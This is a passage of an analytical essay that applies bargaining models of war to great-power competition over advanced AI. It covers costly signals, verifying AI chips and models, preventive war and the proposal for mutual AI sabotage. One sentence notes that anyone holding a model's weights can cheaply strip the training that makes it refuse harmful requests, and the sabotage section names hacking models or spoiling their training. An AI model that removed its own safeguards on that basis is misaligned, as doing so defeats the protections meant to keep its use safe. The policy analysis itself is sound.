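| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty is at least V |
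| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least V |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state gains more from avoiding an early war. Suppose war would cost A 10 (c), and dominating B later would be worth 50 (V) to an aggressive A. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to prevent the war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 60. An aggressive state would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing from it. Installment costs have the same defect. With signals of resolve, by contrast, the state that wants to deceive is not the one willing to pay more.

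Tying hands and reducible costs work by making it unprofitable for even an aggressive A to exploit B, and they don't normally reveal which kind of state A is either. Patell and Guest find an exception: an aggressive state might refuse to tie its hands if it would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could not use while its rival caught up. The problem is therefore only partly one of information, because B also needs A's future incentives to change.

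The penalty must be at least V, which could be enormous. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other states might no longer be able to punish a country that dominated them. A penalty that matters to the United States today may be trivial once it has powerful AI, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

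They think a deposit is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. But if the United States gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. One solution is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips permanently in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. The deposit would still have to be large enough to deter an attack, and a dominant United States might take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the country it wanted to attack at the same time.

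Intentions can also change. Even if today's leaders are sincere, power may change them, and their successors may not be sincere. In the model, B will fight despite a convincing signal if it thinks the chance of such a change is greater than c/L.

Patell and Guest also discuss ways to make trampling impossible, such as weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. For the near term, they suggest combining weaker measures, including AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty and a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force. Some of these measures could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon announced stricter rules for secret AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming.

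Their conclusion depends on what the rival believes. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it, credible reassurance would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They think real governments are much less certain. Suppose, again for illustration, that a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can produce such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 30% chance that it would then trample others. The combined chance is 7.5%, below the 10% threshold in the earlier example, and a modest signal might be enough to keep the rival's estimate below that threshold.

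The game leaves out most of what the two states would bargain over. B can fight or wait but cannot negotiate a share of the gains from AI. Restraint means only that A does not threaten B's survival, so a restrained United States could still take nearly all of those gains.

### The inspection dilemma

Rivals who doubt each other's promises could agree to limit their AI and inspect each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states seldom manage this even with ordinary weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government attack or win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

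In Coe and Vaynman's model, A monitors B, which can secretly try to arm. B complies if its expected loss from being caught is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating. The faster B could succeed, the more closely A has to monitor it. Suppose the deal gives B a benefit of 3 over what it would have after being caught, a successful secret programme would give it 12, and each attempt costs 0.2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, A needs about a 26% chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded. If the chance of success is 20%, A needs about a 67% chance. This calculation applies Coe and Vaynman's condition to invented numbers, ignores discounting and holds everything else fixed.

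Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. When inspections reveal more, a state can safely accept only a limited amount of monitoring. No deal can work if deterring cheating requires more monitoring than that.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have shown how to reach him, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

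Limits on battleships between the world wars worked better because spies could see large ships being built, so no inspections were necessary. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a class of missile after American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

AI looks like one of the harder technologies to monitor. Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be harder for weapons that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods, so harder for cyber weapons than for warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian benefits. For example, the same AI model might design a drug or a weapon.

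### Chips, data centres and auditors

Patell and Guest, drawing on Baker and colleagues (2025), divide verification into two parts. A rival would need to know that the AI systems it has been told about are safe for it, and that no other powerful systems are hidden elsewhere.

If inspectors can track most of a country's AI chips, the country will find it harder to run a secret data centre large enough to train a powerful model. The trade-off should be fairly mild, since a chip count need not reveal how a model works. But it also reveals little about what the chips are doing. A rival that had only counted Anthropic's chips would have missed the acceleration there. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause that acceleration, and attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty.

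To learn what a known system can do, inspectors would have to go inside the data centre or test the model. This creates a severe trade-off between verification and secrecy, because such access could expose the model and the methods used to build it, which are what a rival would most like to steal. One visit would not be enough, because anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can for little money undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Inspectors would therefore also have to show that nobody had altered the model since their visit.

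An independent auditor could examine the model and report only whether it complies. Coe and Vaynman think such a third party could avoid the trade-off in principle, if both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies. METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how this might work. METR saw data that no competitor could have seen, but Anthropic removed the evidence, so the public had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Rival governments would probably want more evidence than the public got.

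A device built into the chips could serve the same purpose as the missile sensor by enforcing an agreed limit without exposing the rest of the system. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the hardware might take several years to develop. They describe the technology for verifying what AI systems can do as still at an early stage. Of these proposals, counting chips eases the dilemma most today, but it addresses the part of the problem that was already easier.

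### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Better information can help rivals reach a deal, but it may also affect how carefully they develop AI. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to build a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each can invest in safety, but doing so slows its progress. The winner uses the technology, and the less it has invested in safety, the more likely a disaster is.

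The effect of openness depends on how far apart the two states are in capability. If they learn that one is well ahead, the leader can be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both take less care. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, equals its lead in capability divided by a measure of how much each side minds losing to the other. If that measure is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.09 gives a 90% chance.

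Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is usually safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small advantage makes victory much more likely. They also find that a race in which neither side knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. States that cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them are less willing to do it.

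Patell and Guest think a small lead in AI might compound into a large one. If so, an AI race could be decisive enough that openness would make it more dangerous when the rivals are close. But the model is about accidents, and the two states in it cannot negotiate. Two rivals that discovered they were close might race harder, or they might use that information to agree to slow down, if each could check that the other had done so.

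## Why do deals fail even when nothing is hidden?

Suppose A and B agree on who would probably win a war and how much fighting would harm each side, and each knows exactly what the other wants. Both therefore know the bargaining range. Fearon argues that they may still fight because of a commitment problem, which arises if at least one of them would later gain by breaking any deal that both prefer to war.

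In Fearon's models, deals fail partly because the two sides distrust each other. Each side knows that the other would rather avoid the cost of war and always will, but it can also predict what a stronger rival would demand. Most accounts of the security dilemma instead attribute distrust to intentions that are hidden or could change.

### Preventive war

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest." Fearon finds the usual explanation of preventive war incomplete. It holds that a declining side would rather fight now than face an attack later. But a later war would be costly too, so the two sides should be able to settle then as well. The rising side also doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and promise more later.

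To see why the promise fails, suppose the stake produces a benefit worth 1 in every period, like the yearly income from a province, and A and B divide that benefit anew each time. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole benefit from then on, minus the fraction d that the war destroyed. Each side weights the next period by its discount factor δ, which is close to 1 if the side is patient.

In Powell's version, A's chance of winning is p today, rises by Δ in the next period and then stays there. B, the declining side, makes the offers. After the shift, A could get (p + Δ)(1 − d) a period by fighting, so B has to offer it that much and keeps the rest. If B fights today, it expects (1 − p)(1 − d) a period. The most A can do to make waiting attractive is to let B have the whole of today's benefit. B therefore fights if

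(1 − p)(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)].

Both sides of this inequality are averages per period. The term 1 − δ is the weight of today's benefit in that average, and it shrinks towards zero as B becomes more patient. For very patient rivals, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the running example (p = 0.5, d = 0.2), the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

| Rise in A's chance of winning (Δ) | Least A will accept afterwards | What B keeps | What B expects from fighting now | Result |
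|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 | Peace |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | B is indifferent |
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.40 | War |

In the last row, if A and B could bind themselves to split every period's benefit evenly, each would get 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it expects from war today. A would sign such a deal, but both sides know today that A could get 0.64 by fighting in the next period and would then refuse to go on accepting 0.5.

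If B did wait, the two sides would settle peacefully, with B keeping 0.36. Fearon concludes that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. He gives the example of the war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia. But it would have controlled enough oil to push up the price, and one could predict this without knowing Saddam Hussein's future intentions. On this reading, the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining that bargaining power.

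The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose δ is 0.95. If A's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 in one period, waiting is worth at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.392 a period to B, so B fights. If A's chance rises to 0.65 first and reaches 0.8 a period later, B can have the whole benefit for two periods before its share falls to 0.36. Waiting is then worth about 0.42, and B keeps the peace. A accepts these terms because it will gain more later than it could by fighting now. If δ were above about 0.97, though, B would fight in both cases. (These figures extend Powell's model and are not his.)

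### When the rising side makes the demands

In Fearon's own version, A makes a demand in each period, and B either accepts it or fights. He also counts the cost of war once, when the war happens, instead of as a lasting loss. Let A's chance of winning be p₁ today and p₂ from the next period on. Once A is stronger, it will demand the most that B would concede without a fight, which is p₂ + c_B(1 − δ). Here c_B is B's cost of war measured against one period's benefit, and multiplying it by 1 − δ spreads that single cost over all the periods to come. As before, the best A can do for B in the meantime is to let it have all of today's benefit. This is not enough to prevent war if

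δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

The formula holds as long as A's later demand does not exceed the whole stake.

For example, suppose δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning starts at 0.5, and B would lose one full period's benefit by fighting (c_B = 1). Fighting today is worth 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4 to B. If A's chance is about to rise to 0.6, A will then demand 0.7 and leave B with 0.3 a period. Even if B gets the whole benefit this period, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = 3.7, so B fights. If A's chance rises only to 0.55, B keeps 0.35 a period and waiting is worth up to 4.15, so there is no war. A smaller shift is enough for war here than in Powell's version, largely because A takes the whole gain from avoiding war.

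B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting in the next period rather than accepting A's larger demand, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to fight today. But A knows that B will prefer to give in when the time comes.

### Germany's fear of Russia

Before 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's army was growing dangerously strong. Fearon points out that this growth would have mattered even if Russia never attacked, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and the Near East, where its interests conflicted with Austria's. Austrian and German leaders feared that Russian support for the Slavs would destabilise Austria-Hungary from within.

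The two sides could in principle have made a deal in which Russia promised not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Germany and Austria would then have had less reason to fight before Russia grew stronger. Fearon thinks this promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Austria would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive policy from a stronger Russia, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whether or not it wanted to conquer anyone.

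Fearon treats Germany's fear of decline as only one cause of the First World War. When the July crisis began, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. A government that had decided to fight Russia before it was too late would not have hoped for this. The fear of decline made German leaders more willing to run a serious risk of war, and the secrets and bluffs of that month turned the risk into a war. Fearon suspects that in other cases too, preventive motives add to the danger from private information.

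### Giving up some of the advantage

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own rise. In the running example, A's chance of winning is about to reach 0.8, and a patient B will attack first. If A could give up a sixth of its new strength, holding its chance just below 0.75, B would not attack, and A would get almost 0.6 a period instead of the 0.4 it expects from war.

Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of compensation this way. In classical balance-of-power politics, when one state gained territory, other states expected it to allow them matching gains, and sometimes it did. Such compensation transfers a source of power. If A instead promised B a yearly payment, A could stop paying once it was strong, whereas handing over a province now changes what A could get by fighting later. The remedy therefore works only if A has a source of strength that it can transfer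 reliably and cannot easily take back.

Another remedy is to make the prize less valuable. Liu and Wen, in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, argue that a rising state may keep trade barriers it could easily remove, because the barriers give its rival less to fight over. They mainly mean a trade war, with embargoes, sanctions or very high tariffs. In their model, the rising state can open its market at any time, but a war would leave the barriers in place permanently.

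Suppose both states are very patient and the declining one's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.4. With an open market, it would attack now. If barriers hold the market below 80% of its potential value, an attack is worth less than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the declining state does better to wait. The rising state can remove the barriers once the shift is over. (This is a simplified case of their condition, with numbers chosen for illustration.)

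Liu and Wen use the model to explain relations between the United States and China. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, trade barriers made a preventive trade war hardly worthwhile for the United States, even though economic power was already shifting towards China. Afterwards trade grew enormously, power shifted further, and in 2018 the United States began a trade war. This sequence fits the model, but it could fit other explanations too. The argument also depends on a trade war making later opening much less likely, because otherwise the winner could still expect to gain the whole market.

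Liu and Wen also cite a model by Schram in which a declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise, and one by Krainin and colleagues in which open capital markets can solve the commitment problem.

### Preemptive war

A side starts a preemptive war to gain the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Many agreements last because a side that cheats today can expect punishment later, but that threat doesn't work here because the gunslinger who was cheated would be dead.

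To apply this to states, let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. A will keep to a deal only if its share x is greater than p_f − c_A. B will keep to it only if x is less than p_s + c_B. Deals that meet both conditions are self-enforcing, because neither side gains by a surprise attack. There are none at all when

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B,

that is, when the advantage of striking first is larger than the combined costs of war.

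Powell writes the same condition as 2f(1 − d) > d, where f is how much attacking first raises a side's chance of winning and being attacked first lowers it. If each side in the running example would win 65% of the time by striking first, attacking is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to each. Together they need at least 1.04 to keep the peace, but there is only 1 to share. If a side that struck first would win only 60% of the time, each would need 0.48, and any division that gave A between 0.48 and 0.52 would keep the peace.

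In the 65% case, an even split would still be better for both sides than war, because only one side can strike first and war leaves them just 0.8 to share. The bargaining range exists, but under any split within it, at least one side would gain from a surprise attack.

An attacker's advantage does not always create a commitment problem. Fearon finds that if the advantage is only that attacking costs less than defending, fewer deals are self-enforcing but there is no commitment problem. Some military technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, which could even make war less attractive to states that care most about survival.

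Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they did not conclude that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then, and striking first also had political disadvantages. Fearon thinks such advantages are more likely to make other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that would hold. In 1914, a few costly signals of resolve were therefore enough to commit both sides to war.

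### Stakes that make their owner stronger

In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Winter War followed. Stalin seems to have thought he needed the islands to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they feared he would use the islands to press for more. They had just seen what he did to the Baltic states. Both sides wanted to avoid the war, and Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to make a believable promise of restraint may have contributed to it. He adds that private information also caused trouble in the negotiations.

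Territory often brings military power with it, but Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that territorial concessions need not raise this problem. In this model, A again makes a demand in each period, and its chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the period before. The two sides never fight if small gains in territory bring only small gains in power, the territory can be divided as finely as they like, and neither side enjoys risk.

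A avoids war by taking a little at a time. Each demand is small enough that B would rather lose the land, and a little of its future power, than fight. Thomas Schelling called this salami tactics. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, each slice is c_B(1 − δ)². With the earlier values (c_B = 1 and δ = 0.9), A takes 0.01 of the territory each period, so if it starts with half, it will have all of it after fifty periods. If territory had no effect on power, A would take 0.1 at once and then stop. Because B fears growing weaker, it resists large demands more firmly, but it still accepts small ones.

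Peace in this model can thus end with one state disappearing, depending on how strongly territory affects power. Suppose that holding 60% of the land gives a state a 70% chance of winning. When the rivals are patient, the larger state will keep growing until it has taken all or nearly all of the smaller one's land. If 60% of the land gives only a 55% chance, the smaller state is stronger than its share of the land suggests, so it will win concessions and the two will approach a roughly equal division. Fearon shows that this pattern does not depend much on who makes the demands, provided that both sides can always choose to fight and the border keeps moving in one direction.

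The peaceful result fails when a small concession brings a sudden jump in power. In an earlier version of the running example, A held only 0.3 of the stake but could expect 0.4 from war, and B kept the peace by conceding another 0.1. Now suppose the only land B can offer includes a mountain pass, and holding the pass would raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. After taking the land, A would insist on 0.64, leaving B with 0.36. If B is patient, it will fight now, while it can still expect 0.4 from war. A would gladly promise to demand nothing more after getting the pass, but B has no reason to believe that promise.

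Fearon gives an extreme example in which the capitals of two states lie on opposite sides of a river, and a state that loses its bank cannot defend itself. If one state becomes stronger, it will want more than half of the territory, but the other cannot safely give up even a strip of riverbank. His real example of land with this kind of military value is the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967.

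In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough. This would make war look very likely, since rivers and mountain ranges are common. Powell shows that the result depends partly on counting the cost of war only once, which makes it negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a lasting fraction d of the stake, and the side that has to make concessions also sets the terms, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war, which is 0.25 in the running example. If the side demanding more sets the terms, a jump of any size can still cause war.

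Even then, war happens only if one side expects more from fighting than from the present division. When two equally efficient states hold roughly equal territory, usually neither does. When one state is far stronger, the weaker has too little left to be worth fighting over. The dangerous cases lie between these extremes. Fearon offers this as a better basis for the old belief that imbalances of power cause wars. Critics ask why the weaker side doesn't just make concessions. Fearon answers that a concession can leave it unable to resist the next demand.

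### One condition behind all three

Powell shows that preventive war, preemptive war and war over sources of power can all arise in the same way. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be the amounts that sides A and B can each secure by fighting at time t, counting all present and future benefits, and let S be the total value of the stake if nobody fights.

Suppose A is about to grow stronger. To stop B from attacking, A must offer it at least M_B(t). A can hand over the whole of today's benefit. But it cannot credibly promise to live on less than M_A(t + 1) from the next period onwards, because it could get that much by fighting. The most it can credibly offer B is therefore S − δM_A(t + 1). War follows if this is less than M_B(t), which is the same as

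δM_A(t + 1) − M_A(t) > S − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is the shift in power towards A over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stake after each party has received as much as it could get by fighting. War follows when the shift exceeds the surplus.

For very patient rivals, this gives the following thresholds, where J is the jump in A's chance of winning when A gains a strategic piece of the stake.

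| | Why A grows stronger | War follows if | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | Its economy or army grows | Δ(1 − d) > d | Δ is above 0.25 |
| Preemptive war | B passes up its chance to strike first | 2f(1 − d) > d | f is above 0.125 |
| Stake that brings power | B concedes a strategic position | J(1 − d) > d | J is above 0.25 |

Preemptive war is the least obvious case, because neither side's army grows. But if B negotiates instead of attacking, A can strike first. That raises A's chance of winning from p − f to p + f, which has the same effect as a sudden rise in its strength.

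In the model, the condition guarantees war, but war can also happen without it. In Fearon's numerical example of preventive war, where A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the shift in power is worth 0.5. If A's cost of war is also 1, the surplus is 2, yet B still fights. The condition assumes that A will later take only what it could get by fighting. When A sets the terms, it also takes the surplus, so B has less reason to wait.

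Powell finds the same mechanism in other scholars' models of coups, long civil wars and democratic transitions. He also applies it to factions within a state and treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem.

### When keeping the peace costs too much

Peace is costly too, which the argument so far has left out. States that deter each other have to keep paying for armies, and Powell shows that this can lead to war even if the balance of power never changes.

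Suppose A and B each control half of the resources in the running example, and each must spend 0.11 a period on its army to deter the other. Peace leaves each of them with 0.39 to consume. A war gives each an even chance of taking everything that survives, and the winner no longer needs an army. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and both sides prefer it. If deterrence cost each side only 0.09, peace would be worth 0.41 and neither would attack. (The numbers are an illustration.)

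In general, if patient states spend m_A and m_B on their armies, at least one will prefer war when m_A + m_B exceeds d. Even below that level, a state may find war attractive if it can improve its odds by secretly rearming before it attacks. Both sides would be better off if they could agree to disarm, but each would then have to trust the other not to rearm.

Powell quotes a 1953 letter about this problem from President Dwight Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. The Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently believed the United States could deter it, but he worried about paying for deterrence indefinitely. The cost, he wrote, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." He added that the United States would then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best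 moment it could choose.

The letter shows that President Eisenhower took the argument seriously, but the United States never launched that war. In *Letter From Eisenhower to John Foster Dulles*, he later counted the costs of "relative security" among the greatest difficulties facing the world. He feared that Americans would tire of paying for it, or that the government would have to impose political and economic controls on them.

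## Could a rapid gain in AI power make a peaceful division unenforceable?

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead in AI is like the declining side in a preventive war. The rival may promise to share what it gains, but once it is strong enough it can take more, so the government may do better to act first. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. He thinks a country that developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons, or find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces.

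A country that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and military cooperation. Delaney points out that nobody could punish a country with a decisive advantage in this way, even if it broke promises made before it gained that advantage. He does not assume the leading country wants to conquer anyone. Other countries would gladly accept its superintelligence if they had a guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone, but without that guarantee they may have a self-interested reason to fight.

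The argument depends heavily on how likely a decisive advantage is. In the running example, two equally strong sides each expect 0.4 from fighting. Suppose B could keep 0.6, the most A would ever concede, for as long as the two stay equal, but would get nothing if A gained a decisive advantage. A patient B should then fight if it thinks the chance of A gaining that advantage is above one third. If B expected only an even split in the meantime, the threshold would be one fifth. (These are our own numbers.) Assuming one country already has superintelligence to itself, Delaney puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50%. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that it was below 10%, because even a superintelligence would struggle to stop nuclear retaliation reliably. The risk a government sees in advance should be lower than these estimates, since it can't be sure that one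 country will get superintelligence alone.

### Nuclear weapons limit the shift

Fearon also argues, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AI is unlikely to let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons. A state can use these weapons against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not forced North Korea to give up its nuclear programme.

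To change this, AI would have to help a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop almost every one the rival used. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The target could make this harder by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Even if missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's main problems.

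He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore hold out if it cares more about the issue. If he is right, even a large lead in AI would give the leader little extra bargaining power over anything its nuclear rival considers vital, so the rival would have little reason to start a preventive war.

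This still leaves much to bargain over. Fearon expects AI to help states take territory from countries without nuclear weapons, and sometimes less important territory from countries that have them. AI could also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. And a state that leads in AI might capture most of the new income from it without invading anyone. A state's threat of nuclear war is more believable when it is defending its own cities than when it is demanding a share of a rival's profits.

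Leaders might also start a war because they wrongly believe that AI will make a rival unbeatable. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly if they expected to lose the AI race decisively. He advises that while the United States is ahead, it should not exaggerate AI's military potential. But he notes that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it to attract investment.

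### How fast would power shift?

A slow shift gives the rising side more time to compensate its rival. Suppose A's chance of winning rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, and both sides value next year's benefit at 95% of this year's. B will attack if the rise takes less than about fifteen months, even if A lets it have the whole benefit in the meantime. If the rise takes longer, A can buy peace by giving up enough of the benefit while it is still growing stronger. (This is our own extension of Powell's model.)

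Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields well before others. He thinks many of its advantages will take years to have a practical effect, because scientists have to check discoveries and factories have to make new products. So he doubts that there will be a single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual and consider the spread and use of AI at least as important as having the best model.

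Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, likewise assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time. Even a state that was temporarily ahead would not know by how much or for how long, so it would have less reason to attempt anything dramatic. They doubt that American export controls are strong enough to change this. In another chapter, Miles Brundage observes that private developers' decisions already change the competitive balance within weeks or months.

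Brundage also expects progress to speed up as AI contributes more to research. This is compatible with a narrow lead. If the leader is six months ahead and both sides gain 10 points a year on some measure of capability, the gap is 5 points. If both speed up to 20 points a year and the leader stays six months ahead, the gap grows to 10 points. If only the leader speeds up, its lead also grows beyond six months.

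The length of a country's lead in AI and the pace of its research do not measure its military or political power. In Fearon's example, an AI produces a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people still have to build the factories, reorganise the armed forces and settle thousands of small disputes along the way. A country that does this well could gain more from AI than the country that developed it first. Mueller suggests that China might therefore let the United States lead, then steal the results and try to use them better. A government following that plan would have little reason to attack the research it hoped to copy.

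A slower race may not be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close the others are to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). A faster, more open race would shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument concerns private information, which more openness could reduce. But speed could make the commitment problem worse, since the declining side would have less time to receive anything in return for waiting.

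### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to protect themselves by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear states can attack the other and survive the retaliation. If one state made an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a model's training or physically damaging the infrastructure. Because every state would expect this response, none would make the attempt.

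The argument by Hendrycks and colleagues holds even if the leader is not hostile, because a state that controlled a superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues propose combining the threat of sabotage with restrictions on the spread of advanced chips and efforts to keep others from reaching superintelligence first.

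In the bargaining model, B does not need to trust A's promises if B can reliably stop A from growing too strong. A credible threat of sabotage could therefore replace an enforceable promise, and if the threat worked, B would never have to carry it out.

Critics doubt that the threat would be credible. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, while there is no equally obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. *Refining MAIM*, published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, compares the proposal with established conditions for successful deterrence and finds that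 it does not meet them in its current form.

A state that developed superintelligence before its rivals attacked might also be able to stop the attack. Mazarr concludes that the threat of attack may not deter a state that thinks it can develop superintelligence in time. Each side would watch the other anxiously for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) and place their hopes in stabilising measures to accompany the threat.

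Mazarr also thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side's weapons surviving an attack, so that neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mueller notes that the American AI industry would be hard to keep vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, because it is large, has many spare parts and belongs mostly to private firms.

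Sabotage also creates its own commitment problem. If B can disable A's projects whenever it likes, it can threaten to disable even harmless ones unless A gives it a larger share of the gains. To accept this vulnerability, A would need to trust B's promise to sabotage only dangerous projects.

### Can an early attack stop the shift?

In Powell's model, a war settles the dispute for good, but sabotage does not because the victim can rebuild. In the running example, A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8. B could keep 0.6 per period if the two sides stayed equal but only 0.36 after the shift, so permanently stopping the shift would be worth 0.24 per period to B. The chance of success B needs to justify sabotage depends on how much it would lose through retaliation and reduced trade.

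| Cost of sabotage to B, per period | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 21% |
| 0.12 | 50% |
| Above 0.24 | Not worthwhile even if success is certain |

A temporary delay is worth less. If B gives next year's benefit a weight of 0.9, delaying the shift by two years is worth only 19% as much as preventing it. The delay would be worth more if B could use it to catch up. (These calculations are ours.)

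Mueller likewise argues that when an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success may make it attractive. Some attacks on AI projects would be very cheap compared with ordinary warfare, and an attacker could choose among many weak points. It might hack a model, sabotage a power line or bribe a researcher. The victim might never prove who was responsible.

But Mueller also expects that attacks small enough to conceal would often do less damage. A large missile strike might set a rival back much further, but its victim would know who had launched it and could retaliate. If this is right, a state could more easily get away with slowing its rival than with stopping it. That weakens the case for an early attack, but a state might still be tempted to try a small, covert one.

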